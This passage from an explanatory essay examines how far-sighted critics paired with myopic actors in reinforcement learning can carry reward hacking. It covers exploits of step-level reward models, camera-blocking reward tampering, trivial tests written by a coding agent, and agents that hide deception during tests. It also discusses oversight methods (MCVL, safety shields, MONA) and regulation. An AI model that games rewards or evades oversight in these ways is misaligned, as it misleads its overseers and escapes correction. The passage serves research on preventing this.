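|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −0.7 |

The score keeps rising while the true worth rises and then falls. Testing the scorer on 100 random answers would miss the flaw about nine times out of ten. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains more generally that good accuracy on held-out data isn't enough, because training against a scorer changes which answers it scores. One countermeasure is to subtract a penalty where the scorer's estimates are less trustworthy.

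Step-level reward models have the same weakness. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) built one without using correct answers. A language model checked each step of about 64,000 mathematical solutions 16 times, and the majority verdict became the label. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward model. In one exploit, the model appended extra solution text and earned the full reward of 1.0 while answering almost no test problems correctly. The researchers' reward formula gives a reward only if the output contains a single answer with nothing after it.

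Two other exploits changed the number of steps, one by inflating it and the other by reducing it. Inflation can increase the reward under one of the tested reward formulas, which gives 40% of the reward for the share of steps marked correct and 60% for the verdict on the whole solution. A wrong solution with four correct steps out of five earns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Adding 15 trivial but correct steps raises this to 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, although the answer is still wrong.

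With these exploits under control, the model trained on the learned reward averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model that Rahman and colleagues rewarded for matching the correct answers. But the reward model that scored higher at finding errors was less effective for training. A version that marked steps without explanation scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, the test of finding errors, and training against it produced an average accuracy of 44.1%. A version that explained its verdicts scored 65.7, and training against it produced the 47.4% average.

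*Reward Under Attack* (2026) proposes testing for exploitation by training a model on a step-level reward model's scores and tracking both the scores and the true accuracy on the same problems. If the scores rise and accuracy doesn't, the model has probably found a weakness in the reward model. Exploitation can also happen without updating the model's weights. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes systems in which one model repeatedly revises its work in response to another model's evaluations. The evaluations can become more favorable while the work gets worse. A system that consults its critic during use could fail in the same way.

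### Weak critics and strong critics

A critic that ranks actions poorly can't give the actor much foresight. Suppose a plan needs 20 steps, and the critic scores the right action highest 55% of the time, independently at each step. The actor then completes the plan about 6 times in a million. If the critic is right 95% of the time, the actor completes the plan 36% of the time, and at 99% the figure is about 82%. This applies to harmful plans as well as useful ones.

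With a weak critic, the actor's failures look like incompetence. It wanders, repeats itself or stops too early, as Heath's gridworld agents seem to have done. A low rate of multi-step hacking in such a system is poor evidence that the design is safe, because designers will want to replace the critic with a better one.

A strong critic transfers more foresight to the actor and makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are harder to find. If it badly overrates one action in 100,000, an auditor who checks 1,000 random actions has about a 1% chance of seeing one. An actor that tries a million actions during training will come across about ten, and training will make it more likely to repeat each of them because the critic scores them so highly.

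A critic can also be accurate and still give a harmful action a high score. In the camera example, the re-estimated critic's score of 1.8 for blocking the camera is correct, given a reward that counts boxes. Improving the critic removes accidental overestimates, but it also makes the critic better at recognising hacks that really do earn reward. The second effect matters more for the relocation claim, because an actor that follows an accurate critic with a flawed reward can carry a plan through to the end. When an actor exploits an accidental error instead, it usually gets a high score and then achieves nothing, since there is no reason for independent errors to line up into a working plan.

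### One bad action or the start of a plan

Exploiting an action that the critic overrates is single-step reward hacking, which myopic training doesn't prevent. The solutions with appended text are a clear example. They are also fairly easy to detect, because readers can see the odd addition and a comparison with the correct answers shows that the score is wrong.

The coding agent's trivial tests are harder to classify. If an outcome-trained critic rates them highly, writing them is a single-step hack for the actor but part of a multi-step hack for the whole system. Someone who looks only at the tests may see nothing worse than laziness. Comparing the critic's score with the later reward doesn't expose the hack either, because that check catches only wrong predictions, and the critic correctly predicted that the hack would earn a high reward.

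Updating the critic during training involves a similar trade-off. A co-trained critic can correct an accidental overestimate once the actor has tried the action, while a frozen critic never does, so the actor can exploit the same error indefinitely. But the same updates also train the critic to rate successful hacks highly, as in the camera example. Designers who freeze the critic to prevent this have to find its accidental errors some other way, which takes a lot of computing on long tasks. One batch of attempts in the T1 project took hundreds of hours of computing in isolated test environments.

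## Is a far-sighted critic easier to oversee than a far-sighted policy?

Finding a critic's mistakes is slow, but without a separate critic, designers would have to look for similar mistakes inside a policy trained on long-run reward. There, what the policy has learned about later rewards is mixed in with everything else it has learned. So even if far-sighted optimization does move into the critic, the move could help by putting it where people can examine it.

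### What a separate critic lets designers do

A critic can score actions without anyone taking them. In the two-state camera example, an auditor can look up the value of the state with the blocked camera without anyone blocking it. That value is 1.9 after re-estimation, while the intended task, delivering one box, never yields more than 0.9, so the auditor can tell that something is wrong without having thought of the hack. With a far-sighted policy, the auditor would see only that it is likely to block the camera, and someone would have to let it continue to find out what that leads to.

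This check requires knowing the most that honest work can earn. Farquhar and colleagues knew it in the loan task because they had generated the data themselves, but nobody knows it for a company's profits. When the maximum is unknown, designers can use human forecasts instead. They ask people how well a sample of actions will turn out, compare the answers with the critic's scores, and investigate the largest gaps. For the coding agent's trivial tests, the forecasts and the critic's scores would differ widely.

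Designers can run these comparisons offline on stored situations, and they can freeze the critic so that the results continue to apply. If the system uses its critic while acting, they can also replace a bad critic and change the behaviour immediately. Designs such as DDPG lack this last advantage because the critic's influence remains in the trained actor.

### What the scores leave out

The critic gives a score without reasons, so researchers have to reconstruct them from the network's internal features. A human overseer who dislikes an action can explain the objection, and a colleague can dispute it. The stored situations used to test the critic also come from past behaviour. As the actor improves, it reaches states that the test set doesn't contain, and the critic's errors in those states go unnoticed until the actor acts on them.

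Long-run forecasts are also slow to check. It may take a year to see whether a forecast about next year was right, and one result isn't enough. Suppose one action succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. It takes about 800 attempts at each before the expected difference is twice its standard error. A simulator can supply those attempts for a board game, but not for a company.

Designers can check immediately whether the critic's estimates agree from one step to the next, but this check can miss large errors. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the critic's estimate V(s) is 1 too high in every state where a company has expanded abroad. The target r + γV(s′) is then 0.99 too high, so the mismatch is only 0.01. The error could still determine whether the company expands.

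A separate critic is therefore easier to query than a policy, but over long horizons its outputs are about as hard to verify as a policy's. Two methods from 2026 reduce this difficulty, one by screening what the critic learns and the other by shortening its forecast horizon.

### Screening new experience

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, let a learner train on a new experience only if this looks harmless by its current standards. An experience here is one step: a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The method, MCVL, works as follows:

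1. A learned reward model predicts the reward. If the observed reward is close to the prediction, the learner accepts the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the program copies the learner twice and trains both copies for the same number of updates, typically 5,000 in the gridworlds. Only one copy trains on the new experience.
3. The program runs both resulting policies from the same starting states. It adds up the rewards that the current reward model predicts over n steps, then adds the critic's estimate for everything after that.
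4. If the copy that trained on the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and restarts the episode. If not, the learner accepts it.

The reward model and critic stay frozen only during the comparison, then continue to learn from accepted experience. MCVL thus takes the remedy from the reward-tampering research, which is to have an agent judge possible futures by its current reward function, and applies it to training data.

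In the two-state camera example, suppose the reward model was trained only on honest episodes and predicts 1 for any delivery. While exploring, the agent delivers both boxes and receives 2 instead of the predicted 1, which triggers the check. The copy that trains on this experience learns to block the camera. Under the current standards, blocking the camera and then delivering is worth −0.1 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.8, while delivering at once is worth 0.9, so the program discards the experience. But if the reward model had already predicted 2 for two boxes, the reward would have matched the prediction and the program would have accepted the experience without checking it.

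Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, running each ten times. In one robot task, an arm could earn a false bonus of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 steps. Ordinary learners hacked the rewards, while MCVL performed about as well as agents that learned from the true reward. On the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train.

Much of this protection came from the initial reward model. When the researchers froze that model and accepted every experience, the agent matched the true-reward agents in five of the seven tasks. Screening made a clear difference in a gridworld where the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present. There, nine of ten runs with the frozen reward model and no screening ended below the worst run with the true reward. In the remaining task, where a bucket makes all tomatoes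 look watered, MCVL avoided the hack only because the researchers gave it a model of the world that was unaffected by the illusion.

In another experiment directly relevant to co-trained critics, researchers compared the policy before and after each update, but this didn't reliably prevent hacking. A policy starts to change only once its critic rates the new behaviour favourably, and by then the reward model does too. The critic is therefore useful as a check only before it learns from the new experience.

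Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the return estimates are always within ε of the truth, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the forecast policy's true return by more than 2ε. With an accurate simulator, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, ε is at most 15.7 times the reward model's largest error plus 0.21 times the critic's largest error. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so many small losses can still add up.

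MCVL needs some initial hack-free experience, and without it the method did no better than an ordinary learner. For the gridworlds, the researchers obtained this data by removing the opportunity to hack, which requires knowing about the hack. For the robots, random movements were enough because they almost never triggered the false bonuses. MCVL also can't stop a hack that the reward model already scores highly, such as circling for points in the boat race. The tests used ordinary far-sighted learners, so they don't show how well the screening would protect a myopic actor's critic.

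### A critic that only restricts actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a critic with a narrower role. An ordinary far-sighted policy controls a simulated four-legged robot. The critic doesn't choose where the robot goes and predicts only whether it will avoid a failure, such as a fall, for the next H steps.

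If a proposed action would lower the predicted safety too much, a filter makes a small correction. It approximates the safety condition as a·u ≥ c, where u is the action, a shows how predicted safety changes with the action, and c is the required level. If the proposal u₀ falls short, the filter adds

a(c − a·u₀) / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

Here σ measures the disagreement among several separately trained critics, and λ sets the penalty for missing the required level. Suppose the action is a single number, with a = 2, u₀ = 0.5 and c = 1.4. If the critics agree perfectly, the filter raises the action to 0.7, which meets the condition. If σ²/λ is 4, it raises the action only to 0.6, which is too low to meet it.

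The filter thus corrects less when the critics disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. To compensate, the researchers give more weight to the most pessimistic critics, whose predictions tend to drop in those situations.

The tests subjected the robot to random action errors and sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground. Without a filter, even infrequent action errors made its success rate collapse. The new filter kept success rates higher than an existing type of filter that accounts for only one step did.

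They also varied the horizon H, testing critics trained on flat ground with stronger pushes than in training. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. A critic with a longer horizon can detect a coming fall earlier, but at 50 steps it was harder to train and too cautious. The filter then intervened more often, which reduced returns and sometimes the success rate.

A half-second forecast is also easy to check, since an hour of simulated walking contains 7,200 separate half-second stretches to test it on. This works because falls happen quickly, whereas an agent that blocks a camera or misleads an investor may appear to be doing fine for much longer.

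### Proposing and vetoing

A critic that only vetoes dangerous actions can't make a myopic actor useful. The student would still watch the film, because watching a film isn't dangerous. The foresight has to come from somewhere else, and in the robot experiment it came from the policy's own far-sighted training.

If a critic that proposes goals overrates a harmful action, the actor takes the action because of that error. But if a veto critic mistakes a harmful action for a safe one, the error matters only if the actor has some other reason to take that action.

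How much this helps depends on the actor. Suppose there are 1,000 options, 50 of them harmful, and a veto critic has an independent 2% chance of missing each harmful one. On average, one harmful option gets through. An actor that picks at random among the remaining options chooses a harmful one about 0.1% of the time. But if the harmful options are also the most profitable, as with seizing the neighbours' fields, a profit-maximizing actor chooses one whenever at least one gets through, which is 64% of the time.

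Training the actor together with the veto can make this worse. Ju and colleagues train their policy to propose actions close to the corrected ones, which makes sense for a robot because it gains nothing from falling. An agent that benefits from forbidden actions could instead learn which ones the critic misses, like the agent that compresses its ransomware to get past the scanner.

A veto critic can also block good actions, as the overcautious 50-step critic did. It protects only against the harms it predicts, so a critic that predicts falls won't block a robot from walking steadily into a private garden.

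### Move 37 and the price of human foresight

Designers can make a critic safer by limiting it to what overseers can foresee, but it will miss good strategies that nobody expects. The standard example is AlphaGo's move 37, which top players came to see as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts can understand to the area under a spotlight. Ordinary reinforcement learning can easily produce strategies outside that area, researchers working on better oversight try to widen it, and MONA keeps the actor inside it.

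Going beyond strategies that people understand worked well in Go because the reward, winning the game, was exactly right. When the reward may be flawed, a strange strategy with a high score could be a discovery, or it could exploit an error in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues don't expect people always to notice such strategies or to tell which kind they are. Comparing a critic's scores with human forecasts wouldn't distinguish them either, since it would flag both move 37, a discovery, and the blocked camera, an exploit.

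Whether it is worth giving up plans that nobody understands depends on how much a hack would lose. Suppose such a plan gains 10 if it is good and loses 10 if it is a hack. Following these plans produces a net gain on average if more than half of them are good. If a hack loses 1,000, more than 99% of them have to be good.

More careful approval can reduce this disadvantage. Training can pause while a step is evaluated, so designers could use a prediction market, a tournament or a research project to judge a single step. The agent could also explain its action before the overseer rates it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step hacks more likely, presumably because a persuasive explanation can earn approval for a bad action.

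In 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA advised against using it on the systems of the time. They thought these systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the loss of performance. They recommended better monitoring first, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacks before the hacks caused catastrophic harm. They expected this to change as agents became more capable, especially if agents could copy themselves or prevent developers from correcting them.

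As an exception, they thought MONA might already be necessary where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the monitor may miss some. Training an agent against a weak monitor favours the failures that the monitor doesn't catch, much as a weak antibiotic favours resistant bacteria.

### Should rules judge the actor or the whole system?

In the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose banning sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this because an agent that recognizes a test can behave well until it is over.

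In a 2024 Center for AI Policy podcast with Michael Cohen, the interviewer read out a definition of a long-term planning agent. It is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and it prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen gave long-horizon reinforcement learners as the central example.

A myopic actor with an outcome-trained critic can escape this definition if a regulator examines each part separately. The actor compares only the next scores, and the critic produces no plans. Together they choose actions by their expected long-run results, as the designers intended. The danger that Cohen and colleagues describe remains even if, as a developer might argue, a system that picks one action at a time never produces a plan. If the critic has learned that avoiding human control leads to more reward, the actor will tend to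 choose actions that avoid it.

A regulator who judged the whole system only by how far-sighted it looks could not tell MONA with human approval from a system with an outcome-trained critic, because both are far-sighted. To distinguish them, the regulator would need to know how the developers produced the scores.

Cohen's example of a safer agent, a reinforcement learner in a sealed room with a human user, raises the same issue. The agent's objective covers only the reward from the current episode, which ends before the door opens, so it gains nothing from affecting the world outside. If the designers let a critic score the conversation by its expected effects outside, the agent would have a reason to pursue those effects, even though the room and the short episode would look the same to an inspector.

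Cohen suggested writing the definition into law together with measures of dangerous capability, such as the amount of computation used in training, and exempting systems that purely imitate people. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, takes up the concern about long-term planning agents but criticises training computation as a measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami objects that agents increasingly gain ability from computation done while they run, such as searching through many possible plans.

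He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions have very low risk, regulators would allow 100. The rule covers the whole system however its developers built it, so a one-step actor that follows its critic for 1,000 actions counts as taking 1,000 actions. But the rule relies on each action being harmless by itself, so it would offer little protection if one action could be "run this company's advertising for a month".

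Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring a system's agency directly, and separately from its intelligence, by how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues goals. Regulators could then require tests, set limits for particular industries, and cap agency overall, while insurers could charge more for systems with more agency.

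The proposed measurements, however, come from inside a language model. Simple classifiers would measure the three properties from its internal activity, which developers could adjust to strengthen or weaken each property. Boddy and Joseph say the approach still needs testing. It would be difficult to apply to a system with a separate critic, because classifiers attached only to the actor might detect little persistence while the critic kept steering the actor towards the same distant goal.
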